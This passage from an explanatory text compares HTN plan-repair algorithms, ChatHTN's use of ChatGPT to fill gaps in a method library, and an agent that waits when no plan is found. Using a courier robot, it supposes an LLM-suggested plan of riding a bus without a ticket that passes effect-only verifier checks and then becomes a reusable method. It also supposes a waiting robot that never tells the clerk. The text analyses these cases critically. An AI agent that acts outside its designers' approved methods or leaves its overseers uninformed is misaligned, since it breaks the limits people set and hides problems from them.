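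| Algorithm | What the repaired plan must satisfy | Can the robot now take the train? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The methods must allow the entire sequence, including the actions already performed | no |
| SHOPFixer | The methods must allow the new way of performing the failed task, and all conditions on the remaining methods and actions must hold | yes |
| IPyHOPPER | As for SHOPFixer, except that in the rest of the old plan only the actions' own preconditions must hold | yes |

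Rewrite turns the repair into a new planning problem in which the plan must begin with the actions already performed, and the breakdown becomes an effect of the last of those actions. No method for Travel begins with boarding a bus and buying a bus ticket and then continues by train, so Rewrite finds no repair. The other two treat Travel as a failed task and restart it, which leaves the robot with two tickets.

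The difference between SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER matters when a method has a condition that its actions lack. Suppose the robot plans to post a letter and then take the bus, and the bus method requires a full battery. If the battery runs down on the way to the mailbox, SHOPFixer looks for a repair, but IPyHOPPER continues with the plan because the boarding action requires only that the robot be in Phoenix.

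Rewrite can also find repairs that the others miss, because it can reinterpret the agent's past actions. If two methods begin with boarding the bus, Rewrite can treat the boarding as the first step of either one, as long as that method's conditions held at the outset. SHOPFixer requires the conditions to hold now.

Zaidins and colleagues tested the algorithms on three standard planning domains, with one random disturbance in each run. In the satellite domain, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every plan, while Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%. In one failure, an instrument lost its calibration after being calibrated and aimed. Repeating the calibration would have solved the problem, but the methods always put an observation between two calibrations, so Rewrite could not repeat it.

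In a planetary rover domain, Rewrite failed 99 times, but only 2 of those failures were due to the 300-second time limit. In nearly all the others, it proved that no strict repair existed. IPyHOPPER failed 97 times, and 78 of those failures were timeouts. SHOPFixer failed 35 times.

In the third domain, about filling manufacturing orders, Rewrite repaired everything. Zaidins and colleagues attribute this partly to how they wrote the domain, where preconditions restrict the choice of actions more than methods do. They had also added an action for resetting an order.

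Of the three definitions, only the strict one preserves the library's limits on complete plans. It rules out the second ticket, which the firm might not want to pay for, but also recalibrating an instrument, which hardly anyone would object to. The designers of the satellite methods probably never considered either kind of repair. Under the looser definitions, every step comes from an authored method, but the whole sequence may be one that no author wrote or would have approved.

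### Asking a language model for the missing method

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) fills gaps in the library by querying ChatGPT. Its planner follows almost the same procedure as seek-plan, the simplified version of SHOP given earlier. When no method applies to a compound task, the planner sends ChatGPT the task's preconditions and effects, the current state and the available operators, with instructions to break down the task without inventing operators. It then uses a second prompt to have ChatGPT match its answer to the operators, which produces a sequence of actions. The planner adds these actions to its task list and continues.

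ChatGPT's suggestions can be wrong, so the planner checks them. After the steps for each compound task, it inserts a *verifier task*, an action that changes nothing and has the compound task's effects as its preconditions. If the suggested steps don't produce those effects, the verifier task fails and the planner rejects the steps. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also put verifier tasks after authored methods. To their surprise, combining ChatGPT's steps with carefully written methods sometimes produced plans that did not achieve the task.

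ChatHTN was tested on package delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue. With a complete library, it never called ChatGPT. When a problem was made unsolvable, it called ChatGPT three or four times but returned no plan. Further tests removed single methods, or all the methods for one task, and allowed up to five attempts at each problem because ChatGPT's answers varied. ChatHTN usually succeeded on the first attempt, but it needed four when the main delivery task had no methods.

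Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call the planner sound because every plan it returns achieves the effects of its tasks, but a plan can achieve those effects without following the methods. If Travel and Gobybus both have the effect At(SF), the verifier tasks check only that the robot is in San Francisco.

The procedure makes this worse for the trip. In the published pseudocode, the planner asks ChatGPT for each task separately, both when no method applies and when every applicable method has failed. Suppose the bus company's ticket machine is broken, so the robot cannot buy a bus ticket, but the trains are running. The bus method fails, and the planner asks for another way to perform Gobybus before trying Gobytrain. ChatGPT might suggest boarding the bus and getting out in San Francisco. Those actions are possible and the verifier task succeeds, so the planner would return a plan for riding without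 a ticket, although an authored plan by train was available.

*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN to turn ChatGPT's answers into general methods, which the planner can reuse for other instances of the same task. In two domains, the extended planner called ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems. After one ride without a ticket, the robot's library could contain a general method for riding buses without tickets. An agent that checks only newly generated plans would check the first ride but not the second, because the second plan would come from the library.

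### Waiting instead of searching

The agent that Rizzo and colleagues described in 2026 instead stays idle when its HTN planner finds no plan for the current goal, or no alternative after a failure. It waits until the situation changes enough for the planner to succeed or for the agent to adopt a different goal. Any new goal also comes from the designer's methods.

All of the library's limits still apply here. A courier robot of this kind that had no money would wait in Phoenix until somebody gave it some, or until one of its designer's methods produced another goal, such as returning to the office. It might not tell anyone it was waiting, so the clerk might learn about the problem only when the papers failed to arrive. The designer could add a method that makes calling the clerk a goal whenever the robot has no plan.

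Rizzo and colleagues mention that they could add ChatHTN to the agent for when it finds no plan. The robot would then query ChatGPT for another way to travel instead of waiting, without needing anyone at the firm.
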